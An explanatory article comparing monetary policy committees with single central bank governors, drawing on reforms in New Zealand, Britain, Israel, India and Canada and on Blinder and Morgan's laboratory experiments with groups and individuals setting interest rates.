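# Monetary policy committees and single central bank governors: what the comparison shows about decisions by committee

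## What does it mean for one person or a committee to set interest rates?

Central banks steer inflation and economic activity mainly through one short-term interest rate, called the policy rate. In a few countries, the law lets the central bank's governor set this rate alone. Nearly everywhere else, a monetary policy committee (MPC) sets it by vote or consensus. Many of these committees replaced single governors in the 1990s or later, and economists have since studied whether the change helped. Some had students run simulated economies, alone and in groups, while others compared the records of real central banks. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing what the decision involves, how much the two arrangements differ in practice, and what "better" could mean here.

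### The policy rate and its delays

The Bank of England's policy rate, called Bank Rate, is the interest it pays commercial banks on the money they hold with it, and a change in it influences what those banks charge and pay their own customers, as the Bank's *Inflation and interest rates FAQs* explains. According to the Bank's *About a rate of general interest*, Bank Rate and expectations of its future level affect the longer-term rates that households and firms face and the prices of other assets, then economic activity, and eventually inflation. After a rise, people spend less than they otherwise would have, some firms put off hiring, and prices climb more slowly. This usually takes up to two years, according to the Bank's *How do higher interest rates help to lower inflation?* (2023).

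Whoever sets the interest rate must use noisy figures from the last few months to make a decision that will affect the economy next year. Unemployment may fall slightly because of a lasting change, such as a permanent rise in government spending, or because of a temporary fluctuation that month. The rate-setter should raise the rate in the first case but not the second, because a one-month fluctuation will be over long before a higher rate takes effect.

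Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, turned this problem into a small simulated economy for students to run. (Alan Blinder is a Princeton economist who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in the 1990s; John Morgan was an economist at Berkeley.) The simulation runs in quarters. A change in the policy rate affects unemployment after one quarter and inflation after two, but the students are not told about these lags. Random noise moves unemployment by up to 0.25 percentage points either way each quarter, and at some random point a lasting shock also raises or lowers it by 0.3 points.

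Suppose the economy is in balance, with unemployment at 5%, and the lasting shock pushes it down. The next reading will be between 4.45% and 4.95%, compared with 4.75% to 5.25% without the shock, so a reading of 4.8% could occur in either case. Waiting another quarter helps because the lasting shock keeps pushing unemployment down, to an average second reading of about 4.5%, while a blip fades. But by then the economy has drifted further from balance, and any remedy starts a quarter later. Much of the argument about slow committees is about whether the clearer evidence justifies this delay.

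### Mandate, target and independence

A central bank's mandate is the set of goals that the law gives it, and a target is a number attached to a goal. The British government sets the Bank of England a target of 2% inflation. US law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment but puts no figure on either. Independence here means that the central bank chooses the policy rate without outside pressure, even where politicians choose the goal. Maier's *How Central Banks Take Decisions* describes this as independence in the use of instruments. The Bank of England has it under an Act of 1998, which its *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2025) cites as the source of the Bank's operational responsibility.

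The precision of the mandate affects the whole comparison. Blinder (2005) argued in *Monetary Policy by Committee* that with a precise target, setting the rate becomes in principle a technical job, and policymakers' values shouldn't matter. A vague mandate leaves room for "hawks", who worry more about inflation, to fight "doves", who worry more about unemployment. In practice, no mandate removes this room completely. Vandenbussche (2006), in *Elements of Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Design*, a review of research for the International Monetary Fund, points out that even the strictest inflation target leaves the central bank to decide how fast to return to it after a shock. Committee members may therefore disagree about how the economy works or about what they want from it, and one side can turn out to be right only when the disagreement is about how the economy works.

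### Who decides in law and who decides in practice

Of 21 central banks that Vandenbussche compared at the end of 2003, the law gave the interest rate decision to the governor alone in three, those of Canada, Israel and New Zealand. These governors typically had an advisory committee. In Canada the governor seemed to share the decision with the other members of a six-person Governing Council, although the statute made him alone responsible. Blinder noted in 2005 that New Zealand's advisory committee recorded its votes and kept minutes, but only for internal use. Central bank staff contribute as well, by preparing the forecasts and sometimes recommending a rate.

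A committee can also resemble a single decision-maker, because its chair may have more influence than the other members. The chair often sees the evidence first. At the Reserve Bank of Australia in 2004, the governor and deputy governor discussed drafts of the briefing paper about a week before the meeting, while the external members received only the finished version, shortly before the weekend. A chair may also prevail over the majority. In February 1994, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the policy rate in the United States, favoured a rise of half a percentage point, but their chair, Alan Greenspan, insisted on a quarter point and a unanimous vote, and got both.

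The legal difference still matters somewhat. A single governor can consult every adviser and lawfully overrule them all. A committee chair who tries to overrule the other members risks a revolt, and Blinder thought this risk was enough to keep even a dominant chair from easily pursuing extreme policies. Still, classifying central banks by statute alone will put some of them in the wrong category.

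### Blinder's three kinds of committee

Blinder came to distinguish between types of committee. On what he calls an individualistic committee, members vote their own views, the majority decides, and the chair can lose. His example in 2005 was the Bank of England, whose governor at the time, Mervyn King, sometimes let himself be outvoted. The label still fits, as the Bank set out each member's views for the first time in November 2025, according to Reuters.

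Members of a genuinely collegial committee may argue hard in private, but they settle on a compromise and then all support it. Blinder gave the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) as the example in 2005 and again in *On the Design of Monetary Policy Committees* (2007). On an autocratically collegial committee, the chair more or less dictates the consensus, either by arriving with the decision made or by listening to the debate and then announcing what everyone has agreed. The FOMC was this kind of committee under Greenspan, who chaired it from 1987 to 2006. Blinder ranks the autocratically collegial kind closest to a single governor and the individualistic kind furthest away.

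The dates matter because a committee's type depends on its chair as much as on the bank. By 2007 Blinder was describing the FOMC as autocratic under Arthur Burns, Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan but not, it seemed to him, under their successor Ben Bernanke. Jerome Powell faced no dissenting vote until his eleventh meeting, in June 2019. Kevin Warsh, who took over in 2026 saying that he wanted a "good family fight", faced three dissenting votes at his second meeting, according to the list of first dissents in *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (Burns, 2026), which was drawn from Federal Reserve records.

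Such counts of dissents are not a reliable guide to a committee's type. In the same list, Arthur Burns faced three dissents at his first meeting, Volcker two at his first and four at his second, and Greenspan two at his fourth, yet these are the chairs whom Blinder calls autocratic. Early dissent may mean that members feel free to vote as they like, or only that a new chair hasn't yet brought them into line.

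### Majorities, medians, consensus and dissent

Under majority rule, the member in the middle decides. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) reports that five of the committee's nine members voted to keep Bank Rate at 3.75% and four voted to cut it to 3.5%. The median voter, who is fifth when the nine are ordered by the rate they wanted, therefore wanted 3.75%. If each member prefers the rate closer to their own choice, no other rate can win five votes against the median voter's. The average of the nine votes was about 3.64%, but it did not affect the result. If one member of the majority had switched, the average would have barely moved, but Bank Rate would have been a quarter point lower.

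Consensus is a looser idea. Vandenbussche observes that it can mean everybody agrees or only that most do, and that this vagueness is useful to central banks that want to look united. Under either meaning, a policy change needs more support than a bare majority, which Maier gives as a reason why consensus committees might move more slowly than voting ones. Of 79 monetary policy committees in a 2004 survey that Blinder cites, only 36 took formal votes and only six published the results. When a vote is tied, many central banks, including the ECB, count the governor's vote twice.

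A dissent is a vote against the committee's decision. By FOMC tradition, members who prefer a different rate still support the chair's proposal unless they fundamentally disagree with it. Bank of England members vote for the rate they prefer. One count in Vandenbussche's review is consistent with this difference. Excluding the chairs, members dissented in 16.6% of votes at the Bank of England between 1997 and 2002, compared with 7.8% at the FOMC between 1970 and 2002. This doesn't mean that Bank of England members disagreed twice as much, because the periods differ and a unanimous FOMC vote can hide considerable disagreement, as it did in February 1994.

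### Accuracy, speed and caution

Accuracy means moving the policy rate in the right direction and keeping the economy near its targets. Blinder and Morgan could measure the second part exactly, because they wrote the targets themselves: 5% unemployment and 2% inflation. Their score for each quarter, with U for unemployment and π for inflation, is

100 − 10 × |U − 5| − 10 × |π − 2|

A player who misses the unemployment target by 0.8 points and the inflation target by 1 point, in either direction, scores 100 − 8 − 10 = 82 for that quarter. The score for a game is the average over twenty quarters. A player can do well on one part of accuracy and badly on the other, since someone who moves the interest rate the right way but late may score worse than someone who left it unchanged and was lucky with the noise. Real central banks have no agreed score, and each country gets different shocks.

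The speed of a decision can be measured in new data or in calendar time, and people often confuse the two. Blinder and Morgan use the decision lag, which is how much new data arrives between a change in the economy and the first response to it. They ignore how long a group spends talking, on the sensible ground that nobody cares how many hours the meeting lasts. In the laboratory, every new set of figures comes with a chance to change the rate, so the two measures are equivalent, but they can differ at a real central bank. Warsh plans to cut the FOMC's scheduled voting meetings from eight a year to seven in 2027 and six in 2028, according to Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains*. By 2028, that would stretch the average gap between votes from about six and a half weeks to nearly nine. A committee that needs no more evidence than before would then tend to respond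 later, unless it acts between meetings, as the Fed has sometimes done.

Caution refers to how often and how far the rate moves. Inertia is a tendency to leave the rate alone, or to move it later or in smaller steps than the data warrant, so calling a rate-setter inert always requires judging what the data warranted. A decision can be cautious in size without being late. On 5 November 2026, for example, all nine members of the Bank of England's committee wanted a rise, but eight voted to go from 3.75% to 4% while Catherine Mann wanted 4.25%, as The Business Times reported in *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023*.

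Real central banks are, by most standards, cautious about changing interest rates. Blinder and Morgan note that models that assume the Fed only wants to stay close to its targets produce rates that move far more than the real ones, so economists have to add a penalty for changing the rate before the models fit. Blinder and Morgan added a similar penalty to their experiment, because students in trial runs changed the rate constantly. Each change lost the players 10 points, which lowered their average for the game by half a point.

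Whether caution helps depends on the kind of shock. If the latest figure is noise, it is right to do nothing, because a rate change would create a new disturbance that arrives after the blip has gone and then needs undoing. Earlier rate changes may also still be taking effect. Blinder's hunch in 1996, soon after he left the Fed, was that committees add inertia and that society is on balance better off for it. When a shock lasts, waiting becomes harmful. In the Blinder–Morgan economy, inflation doesn't return to target unaided but drifts away, slowly enough at first that players can miss it, and is then hard to bring back.

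In the autumn of 2026, policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic disagreed about how to respond after a conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. On 28 October the FOMC voted 10–2 to hold its rate at 3.75% to 4%, with US consumer prices up 3.7% on the year. Warsh argued that earlier rises had begun to work and that the coming weeks might bring more clarity. The two dissenters wanted to raise the rate at once. An economist quoted in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) found the hold hard to reconcile with the Fed's pledge to restore price stability.

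In London the governor, Andrew Bailey, had argued for months that the Bank could take its time, partly because its rate had been higher than other central banks' when the conflict began. Mann said in October that the Bank had been slow to reassure markets. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* that the committee had voted 6–3 against raising rates before the November rise. Whether the Bank was prudent to wait or acted too late depends on whether the jump in energy prices fades or spreads into other prices. Because the policy rate takes up to two years to work, the answer may not be clear until 2028.

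## Why did central banks replace single governors with committees?

By the end of the 1990s, committees were already the usual way to set interest rates. Maxwell Fry and colleagues surveyed 88 central banks for a 1999 symposium of central bank governors (Bank of England, *Launch of new book on monetary policy frameworks*) and found that 79 used some form of committee (Lombardelli, Talbot and Proudman, *Committees versus individuals*, 2002). New Zealand, Israel and India have since moved from a governor to a committee, partly for reasons other than setting interest rates more accurately.

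### Counting committees

Other counts from the same period give a similar picture, although they don't all measure the same thing. J.P. Morgan found in 2000 that 29 of 34 central banks explicitly left the decision to a committee of three to eighteen members. Morris and Lybek (2004), in *Central Bank Governance*, studied 101 central bank laws covering 113 countries and found that 95 of the laws provided for an implementation board, which adjusts the central bank's instruments to meet a target. These boards don't all have the same job, because in some countries a separate board chooses the target, as Vandenbussche points out.

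Single governors seem to be rare, though the surveys below don't give an exact number. *Boards or committees tend to set monetary policy*, which reports a survey by the trade publication Central Banking, covers who has the final say at 34 central banks. Of these, 24 named a board or committee and nine belonged to the euro area, where the ECB's Governing Council decides. Only one set monetary policy in some other way. Central Banking's 2026 governance survey, reported in *Roughly 40% of central banks lack a monetary policy committee*, found that 25 jurisdictions, or 38.5% of the sample, had no monetary policy committee (MPC). But 95.4% of the sample had a governing board, so most of those 25 must have had one, and a board that votes on the policy rate is effectively an MPC. *Diverse Views in Monetary Policy* (Blanchflower and Levin, 2023) reports that Canada was the only advanced economy without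 a committee in March 2023.

Maier adds that no country has ever replaced a committee with a single decision-maker. The claim predates his paper. He takes it from a book edited by Lavan Mahadeva and Gabriel Sterne in 2000, which also contains the survey by Fry and colleagues. Later counts can't confirm it, because a count taken at one date doesn't show what each country had before. The changes in New Zealand, Israel and India all went from governor to committee, which fits the claim, but one of the many central banks that researchers rarely study could have gone the other way.

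### Why New Zealand chose a single governor

New Zealand is the most useful case because its parliament deliberately gave one person control of monetary policy. By the late 1980s, inflation had been above 10% for almost a decade, and economic growth was the lowest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Politicians could also manipulate interest rates to help themselves get re-elected, and the country had no tradition of central bank independence. Both major parties voted for the law that transferred control to the governor, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand.

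The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 gave the bank a single goal, price stability, and made the governor solely responsible for pursuing it. The finance minister and each new governor signed a public agreement that set an inflation target. A board of directors monitored the governor's performance, and the government could dismiss the governor if it was inadequate. Ministers could change the goal only through a formal order, which prevented them from doing so quietly. The New Zealand Treasury's *Reserve Bank Act review*, a March 2018 analysis for the cabinet, explains that this combination of independence and individual accountability was meant to make the promise of low inflation believable.

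A committee would have weakened the threat of dismissal. With one governor and one target, the government knew whom to hold responsible and for what. But if seven people vote 4–3 for a policy that misses the target, the government can't easily decide whom to dismiss. Dismissing all seven would punish the three who voted against the policy, while dismissing only the chair might punish someone who lost the vote.

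By most accounts the system worked. Inflation and output were less volatile in the 1990s than in the previous two decades. The reviewers who later recommended replacing the single governor agreed that the system had been very successful in reducing inflation.

### How a committee grew up under the 1989 Act

New Zealand's governors consulted an advisory group that included two people from outside the bank. According to Price and Wadsworth's *Effective monetary policy committee deliberation in New Zealand*, when the economy seemed close to a turning point, one adviser would make the best case for higher interest rates and another the best case for lower ones, so that the group didn't stay with the current rate by default.

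In 2001 the economist Lars Svensson reviewed monetary policy for the New Zealand government and recommended giving the decision to a formal committee. The law did not change, but in 2013 the Reserve Bank created a Governing Committee of the governor, the deputy governors and the assistant governor. The committee tried to reach a consensus on every major decision, and its members defended the result together in public.

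The governor kept a veto, however, because the Act still made the governor responsible for the outcome. The other members were the governor's subordinates, which may have made them less willing to disagree. The committee also had no basis in law, so the next governor could have abolished it.

### The case for change in 2018

A new government announced a review of the Act in November 2017. It asked the reviewers for changes to the law that would introduce a committee with outside experts. This largely settled the outcome, so the Treasury did not consider options that kept the governor as sole decision-maker. The review is therefore not an independent finding that committees are better, but its arguments are worth examining.

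New Zealand's finance minister appointed a three-member Independent Expert Advisory Panel, whose *Review of the Reserve Bank Act* (2018) said that a committee should make better decisions on average because its members would bring different perspectives and limit the influence of any one person's extreme views. The Panel also wanted to strengthen public support for such a powerful body. It conceded that the single governor had served the country well.

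The Treasury also argued that a second goal would make a single governor harder to hold accountable. The bank had for years weighed inflation against jobs and output, and the government now wanted to add employment to its legal goals. A governor who lets inflation run slightly high to protect jobs may be doing what the law requires, so a missed inflation target would no longer prove failure. The threat of dismissal had worked best with a single goal, so adding a second removed much of the reason for having a single governor.

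This explains how the country could reasonably have chosen one governor in 1989 and a committee thirty years later. It shows only that a single governor had lost one of his advantages, not that a committee chooses better interest rates. To support the claim that committees make better decisions, the Treasury relied on academic research, and Price and Wadsworth cited laboratory experiments by Blinder and Morgan.

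The Panel wanted the committee to publish differences of opinion without names or vote counts. The Treasury wanted it to publish the vote count too whenever members disagreed, because a committee is harder to hold to account through dismissal than a single governor and so has a greater need to show how it reached its decision.

Parliament amended the Act in late 2018, and the new committee took over on 1 April 2019. It had four members from the bank, including the governor as chair, and three from outside. The members were to aim for consensus and vote only if they couldn't reach it.

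### The committee's record since 2019

The members decided by consensus for the first four years. They first split in May 2023, when five voted to raise the policy rate from 5.25% to 5.5% and two voted to leave it unchanged. In August 2025 they split 4–2 over how far to cut it. The majority chose a quarter point, to 3%, and the minority wanted half a point. The public did not learn who had voted which way. The votes show that members were willing to disagree on the record, but not whether the majority was right.

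The committee also went through two changes of leadership in 2025. Adrian Orr, governor since March 2018, resigned in March. His deputy, Christian Hawkesby, ran the bank until Anna Breman arrived from Sweden's central bank on 1 December. The committee kept meeting throughout and lowered the rate in steps from 3.75% in February to 2.25% in November. Under the old law, the decision would have passed from one person to another each time. The steady cuts fit the idea that a committee provides continuity, though a weak economy might have led any successor to make similar cuts.

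Comparing New Zealand's inflation before and after the committee took over in April 2019 is a poor way to judge the committee, because too much else changed. The employment goal came into force at the same time, and a later government removed it in December 2023. Orr had been governor for only a year when the committee took over. The pandemic began less than a year after that, and inflation passed 7% in 2022. But inflation rose even higher that year in the United States and Britain, which had had committees for decades, and in Canada, where the law still named one person.

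The difference between the two periods was also smaller in practice than in law. The Governing Committee had been making decisions by consensus since 2013, so a comparison of the years just before and just after 2019 mostly compares two committees. The later one had outside members and no veto for the governor. A comparison with New Zealand before the Governing Committee has to use the years before 2013, when the shocks and the governors were different.

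### Britain, Israel and India

In Britain the single decision-maker was a politician, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), who set the interest rate until 1997. On 6 May 1997 a new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, wrote to the governor of the Bank of England to hand the decision to a new committee at the Bank. Lombardelli and colleagues date the committee from that day, but the government only introduced the bill that autumn, and it became the Act of 1998.

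The Bank of England's *The inflation target five years on* explains that Gordon Brown kept the power to set the inflation target, then 2.5%, and gave the committee the job of meeting it. Britain took interest rate decisions away from a politician and gave them to a group on the same day. If decisions improved afterwards, part of the reason may be that committee members didn't have to win elections, an advantage that a single independent governor would also have had.

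The committee included outside members from the start. An early member recalled for the Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer policy questions, that one purpose of this was to avoid groupthink, a group's tendency to stop questioning a shared view. The first members also had to discuss how free each of them should be to take their own position.

Israel's change was narrower. Before 2011, its governor met with a forum of managers who voted on the interest rate, but their votes weren't binding. According to *Measuring Communication Quality of Interest Rate Announcements* (2025), governors sometimes went against the majority. The International Monetary Fund urged Israel in March 2005 to create a committee by law. Israel passed the law in 2010, and the committee began work in 2011 with three members from the central bank and three representatives of the public. The governor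 could already draw on the managers' knowledge, but he now had to accept the committee's decision if he lost the vote.

India's governor also had advisers but made the final decision until 2016. Parliament then amended the central bank's founding law to create a committee of six, three from the bank and three appointed by the government. The governor has a second vote if the vote is tied. The committee made its first decision in October 2016. The same amendment wrote an inflation target into the law, so comparing India's results before and after 2016 can't separate the effect of the committee from that of the target.

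### Canada's committee without a law

Canada has gone furthest toward committee decisions without changing its law. In 1994 the Bank of Canada set up its Governing Council, which began to make interest rate decisions by consensus. Siklos explains in *Pull Back the Curtain, Let Us See How Monetary Policy is Formed* that Gordon Thiessen, the governor who created the council, was expected to announce its view without mentioning the other members. The law continued to hold the governor alone responsible.

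Eichenbaum (2019), in *Monetary Policy No Place for One-Person Rule*, called on the next finance minister to review this arrangement, which a parliamentary committee had last examined in 1992. He objected that the law allowed a future governor to ignore the council. Siklos was more concerned about secrecy. He thought the members probably disagreed at times and the public should hear their arguments. When only the consensus is published, outsiders can't easily tell whether the council made the decision or went along with the governor's.

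Canada also shows why counts of committees need care. Vandenbussche's survey of laws classed Canada as having a single governor, but a survey that counted "some form of committee" could reasonably include it.

### What a committee was meant to provide

Not all of the reformers' reasons require a committee that votes. The RBA Review (2023), an inquiry into Australia's central bank, quotes Mervyn King's description of the MPC as "an institutional response" to ignorance about the economy. Several experts know more than one, and each may notice something that the others miss. Maier gives the example of members who learn about particular industries from their own contacts. But a single governor can get this knowledge by asking for advice, as the governors of Israel and New Zealand did. Pooled knowledge therefore supports giving a group a vote, rather than just consulting it, only if governors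 ignore good advice or people prepare more carefully when their vote counts.

A committee protects against extreme views only if its members can vote. A governor who worries far too much or far too little about inflation can listen to every adviser and still set the wrong rate, but a committee can outvote such a governor. It can also outvote a governor whose view is unusual because he or she has spotted a problem early. Whether the protection is worth having depends on which kind of governor is more common, and none of the reformers' arguments shows which.

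A country could reasonably want a committee for its legitimacy, even if it made no better decisions than a single governor. Central bankers hold great power without being elected, and the New Zealand Panel hoped that a committee with outside members would earn wider public support. The Panel also wanted the finance minister to appoint every member, to give them democratic legitimacy. A committee isn't always better for legitimacy, however. In 1989 New Zealand wanted voters and ministers to know exactly who was responsible, and a single governor served that purpose better.

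Continuity depends on how members' terms are arranged. In the United States, the seven members of the Federal Reserve's board serve terms of up to fourteen years, and one term ends every two years, so a single president can't easily replace them all at once. New Zealand's Panel recommended overlapping terms of four and five years. Maier also cites the economist Charles Goodhart's argument that a governor who decides alone may face strong personal pressure, which the members of a committee can share. Sharing the pressure protects the central bank's independence but makes responsibility harder to assign, a problem the 1989 Act was designed to avoid.

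### Does popularity show that committees are better?

Lombardelli and colleagues wrote that "by weight of numbers" people seemed to accept committees as superior. They ran an experiment rather than rely on this, because comparable data from real central banks were scarce. Still, if nearly every country has chosen a committee and none is known to have gone back to a single governor, it is natural to infer that committees work.

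How strongly this supports committees depends on whether the countries decided independently. Suppose that committees and single governors start with even odds of being the better system, and that each country, judging independently, picks the better one 60% of the time. Each choice of a committee then multiplies the odds in favour of committees by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each choice of a single governor divides them by 1.5. With 79 countries choosing committees and nine choosing single governors, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 70, or about two trillion to one. If instead only three countries judged for themselves, all three chose committees, and the rest copied them, the odds are 1.5 cubed, or about 3.4 to one.

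Real countries fall somewhere between these two cases, but there is plenty of evidence of copying. The New Zealand Treasury listed matching international practice as a benefit in itself. The IMF recommended a committee to Israel when, as Vandenbussche reports, academics and central bankers were coming to regard committees as best practice. Eichenbaum argued for a review of Canada's law partly because the country was isolated among advanced economies. Price and Wadsworth warn that when committee members reveal their preferences in turn, later speakers may follow earlier ones before the group has considered all the evidence. Countries that reform their central banks in turn can make the same mistake.

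Copying can be sensible, since a country may have watched others try committees and liked the results. But those results are hard to interpret because committees often arrived alongside other reforms. Britain combined its committee with independence from ministers, and India combined its committee with an inflation target. In Mauritius, a 2004 law gave the central bank more independence and also provided for a committee. Inflation targeting was spreading over the same years, and about 27 central banks had fully adopted it by the start of 2012, according to *State of the art inflation targeting* (Hammond, 2012). A government that saw lower inflation in these countries could easily have credited the committee with the effects of independence or the target.

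In the 1990s, New Zealand's central bank had independence and an inflation target but a single governor, and inflation came down and stayed low. A committee wasn't necessary for that success, though it might have improved on it. Testing that possibility requires comparing many countries while trying to hold the other reforms constant.

The absence of any known return from a committee to a single governor is weak evidence that committees decide better. To abolish a committee, a government would usually have to change the law and explain why one person should have more power, which would be awkward even if the committee were no better than a governor. Single governors have also tended to last. New Zealand kept its single governor in law for about thirty years, and Canada's law still gave authority to a single governor decades after the Governing Council was created, but nobody took this as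 proof that single governors decide better.

The voluntary committees are stronger evidence because the governors who adopted them knew the job from experience and gave up some of their own influence. In Canada in 1994 and New Zealand in 2013, the central bank began making decisions by consensus although the law let the governor decide alone. These governors may have thought a group would decide better, and they may also have wanted others to share the blame for unpopular decisions. New Zealand's governor kept a veto in case the group got it wrong.

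## Do groups set interest rates better than individuals in the laboratory?

In a laboratory, the same people can face the same problem alone and then as a group, so the comparison isn't confused by other reforms introduced at the same time. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) reports two experiments of this kind with students, most of them Princeton undergraduates. The students played a guessing game about coloured balls in one and managed the simulated economy with a hidden shock in the other. Blinder and Morgan expected the groups to be slower but had no firm view on whether they would decide better. The groups decided better and were no slower. The journal version, *Are two heads better than one?* (2005), has the same main findings.

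### Guessing the colour of the balls

The first experiment left out economics so that students would not bring in theories about the economy. A computer simulated an urn that held equal numbers of red and blue balls. Just before one of the first ten draws, chosen at random, the mixture changed to 70% of one colour and 30% of the other. A player drew one ball at a time, with each ball going back into the urn, and could stop at any point to guess which colour had become more common. The students knew all of this except when the change would come and in which direction. Each draw represents a new set of economic figures, and the guess represents a decision to raise or cut the policy rate.

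A round started with 40 points. A correct guess added 60, and every draw between the change and the guess took away one, whether the guess came late or early. If C is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the number of draws between the change and the guess, the score was

40 + 60 × C − L

If the mixture changed on the 8th draw and the player guessed after the 15th, a right answer scored 93 and a wrong one 33.

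With these numbers, players do better to wait for more evidence before guessing. Suppose a player knows that the change has already happened. Each red ball then multiplies the odds that red is the common colour by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each blue ball divides them by the same amount. A lead of two red balls makes red about 84% likely, and a lead of three makes it about 93% likely. The extra certainty is worth about five points, while waiting until one colour leads by three takes about three more draws on average, so guessing at a lead of two is a mistake. Real players don't know whether the change has happened, which makes the same lead weaker evidence. Blinder and Morgan couldn't work out the best strategy exactly, but they believed that students generally guessed too soon.

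Each session had five students. They played ten rounds alone, thirty as a group around one computer, ten more alone, another thirty as a group and a last ten alone. During group play they could talk freely, and each received the group's score. Twenty sessions produced 1,200 group rounds and nearly 3,000 individual ones. A typical student earned about $15 for just under an hour.

Groups averaged 86.8 points and individuals 83.7. Groups named the right colour 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals. A correct guess earned 60 points, so this five-point gap in accuracy accounts for nearly all of the difference in score. Groups made their guess an average of 6.6 draws after the change and individuals 6.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

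Blinder and Morgan calculated that even a perfect strategy could not average more than 89.25 points. The groups' three-point lead over the individuals was therefore more than half of the largest lead possible.

Practice explains some of the groups' advantage. Every student started alone, so the rounds they played with the least practice were all individual ones, and scores rose over the first ten or twelve rounds. When Blinder and Morgan dropped the first ten rounds of each kind of play, the advantage shrank from 3.7% to 2.3%, though it remained statistically significant. But practice can't explain why scores fell both times the students went from group play back to playing alone, since people who were only getting better at the game would have kept improving.

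### The simulated economy

For the second experiment Blinder and Morgan replaced the urn with an economy. Every student had taken at least one course in macroeconomics, and knew that a higher interest rate lowers inflation and raises unemployment after a delay. None of them knew the two equations that produced the figures on the screen. In these equations U is unemployment, π is inflation and i is the policy rate, all in per cent, and t is the quarter. Unemployment followed

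U(t) − 5 = 0.6 × [U(t−1) − 5] + 0.3 × [i(t−1) − π(t−1) − 5] − G(t) + e(t)

Unemployment returns to 5% only gradually because the first term on the right carries 60% of any gap into the next quarter. The second term raises unemployment when the real interest rate (the policy rate minus inflation) is above 5% and lowers it when the real rate is below 5%. G is the lasting shock to demand, which moves from zero to +0.3 or −0.3 in one of the first ten quarters, and e is the random noise.

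Inflation followed

π(t) = 0.4π(t−1) + 0.3π(t−2) + 0.2π(t−3) + 0.1π(t−4) − 0.5 × [U(t−1) − 5] + w(t)

Inflation is a weighted average of its last four values, plus half a point for every point unemployment was below 5% in the previous quarter, plus its own noise (w). Because the four weights add up to one, inflation doesn't return to 2% on its own. Once it has risen, it comes down only if unemployment spends some time above 5%.

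Suppose the economy starts in balance, with unemployment at 5%, inflation at 2% and the policy rate at 7%, and a shock of +0.3 arrives in the first quarter. The table leaves out the noise and shows what happens if the player keeps the rate at 7%.

| Quarter | Unemployment (%) | Inflation (%) | Real interest rate (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.70 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 97.0 |
| 2 | 4.52 | 2.15 | 4.85 | 93.7 |
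| 3 | 4.37 | 2.30 | 4.70 | 90.7 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 2.48 | 4.52 | 87.5 |
| 8 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 70.2 |

Unemployment falls by 0.3 points at once. In the second quarter, 60% of that fall carries over and the shock takes off another 0.3 points, so unemployment is 5 − 0.18 − 0.3, or 4.52%. Inflation reacts a quarter late and rises to 2.15%. In the third quarter, the player still hasn't changed the policy rate, but higher inflation has lowered the real rate from 5% to 4.85%. This pushes unemployment down a little further, which raises inflation and lowers the real rate again. The score is still about 91 after three quarters, but it drops to about 70 after eight.

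The policy rate has to rise because the shock has raised the real rate at which the economy balances. To keep unemployment at 5%, the interest-rate term must cancel the shock, so 0.3 × (real rate − 5) must equal 0.3. This requires a real rate of 6%, which with inflation at 2% means a policy rate of 8%.

Even a player who reacts straight away needs a rate above 8% for a while. Suppose the player raises the rate to 8% after seeing the first quarter's figures. Inflation is 2.15% by the time the new rate applies, so the real rate is only 5.85%. Unemployment stays below 5%, and inflation keeps creeping up. Players could change the rate only in whole percentage points, so the next step is 9%. That brings inflation down, but the player then has to return to 8% before unemployment rises too far. Each change also incurs the 10-point deduction.

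The 10-point deduction for changing the interest rate was small compared with the points lost by doing nothing, except near the end of the game. Each game stopped after twenty quarters, and students generally worked out that a change in the last few quarters would lose them more points than it gained. Central bankers have no last quarter, so this part of the students' behaviour has no real-life counterpart.

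The experiment again had twenty sessions of five students, but each game took much longer than a round with the urn. In each session, the students played ten games alone and ten as a group, then repeated the sequence, which gave 2,000 individual games and 400 group games in total. They earned 25 cents for each point of their average score, and most took home $21 or $22 out of a possible $25.

### Higher scores and fewer wrong moves

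The groups did better in this game too, and by a similar margin.

| | Urn: alone | Urn: group | Economy: alone | Economy: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 83.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Wrong colour, or wrong first move | 15.7% | 10.7% | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Average decision lag | 6.40 draws | 6.60 draws | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |

Individuals lost an average of 14.7 points out of 100 and groups lost 11.7, about a fifth fewer. In the simulated economy, this three-point difference means that the groups' combined misses on unemployment and inflation were about 0.3 percentage points smaller in an average quarter, or somewhat less if the groups also saved points by changing the rate less often.

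Students first moved the interest rate in the wrong direction, such as cutting it when the shock required a rise, 15.7% of the time when they played alone and 9.5% when the same students played together. The direction of the first move doesn't directly affect the score, but a player who gets it wrong adds to the drift and then loses points for the extra change needed to undo it.

Some of these mistakes happened because the students acted too early rather than because they misread the evidence. In 15.2% of all games, the player or group changed the rate before the shock had arrived, when the direction could only be right by luck. If half of these premature moves went the wrong way, they would account for about half of all the wrong first moves.

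Groups and individuals differed more in reliability than in average score. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores scatter around their average, was 10.1 points for individuals and 4.7 for groups. A score of 75 was about one standard deviation below the average for individuals, which is a fairly ordinary bad result, but nearly three below the average for groups, which is rare. Someone choosing between a governor and a committee might reasonably care more about this than about the three-point difference in average scores, since a country has only one monetary policy at a time and can't average it with others.

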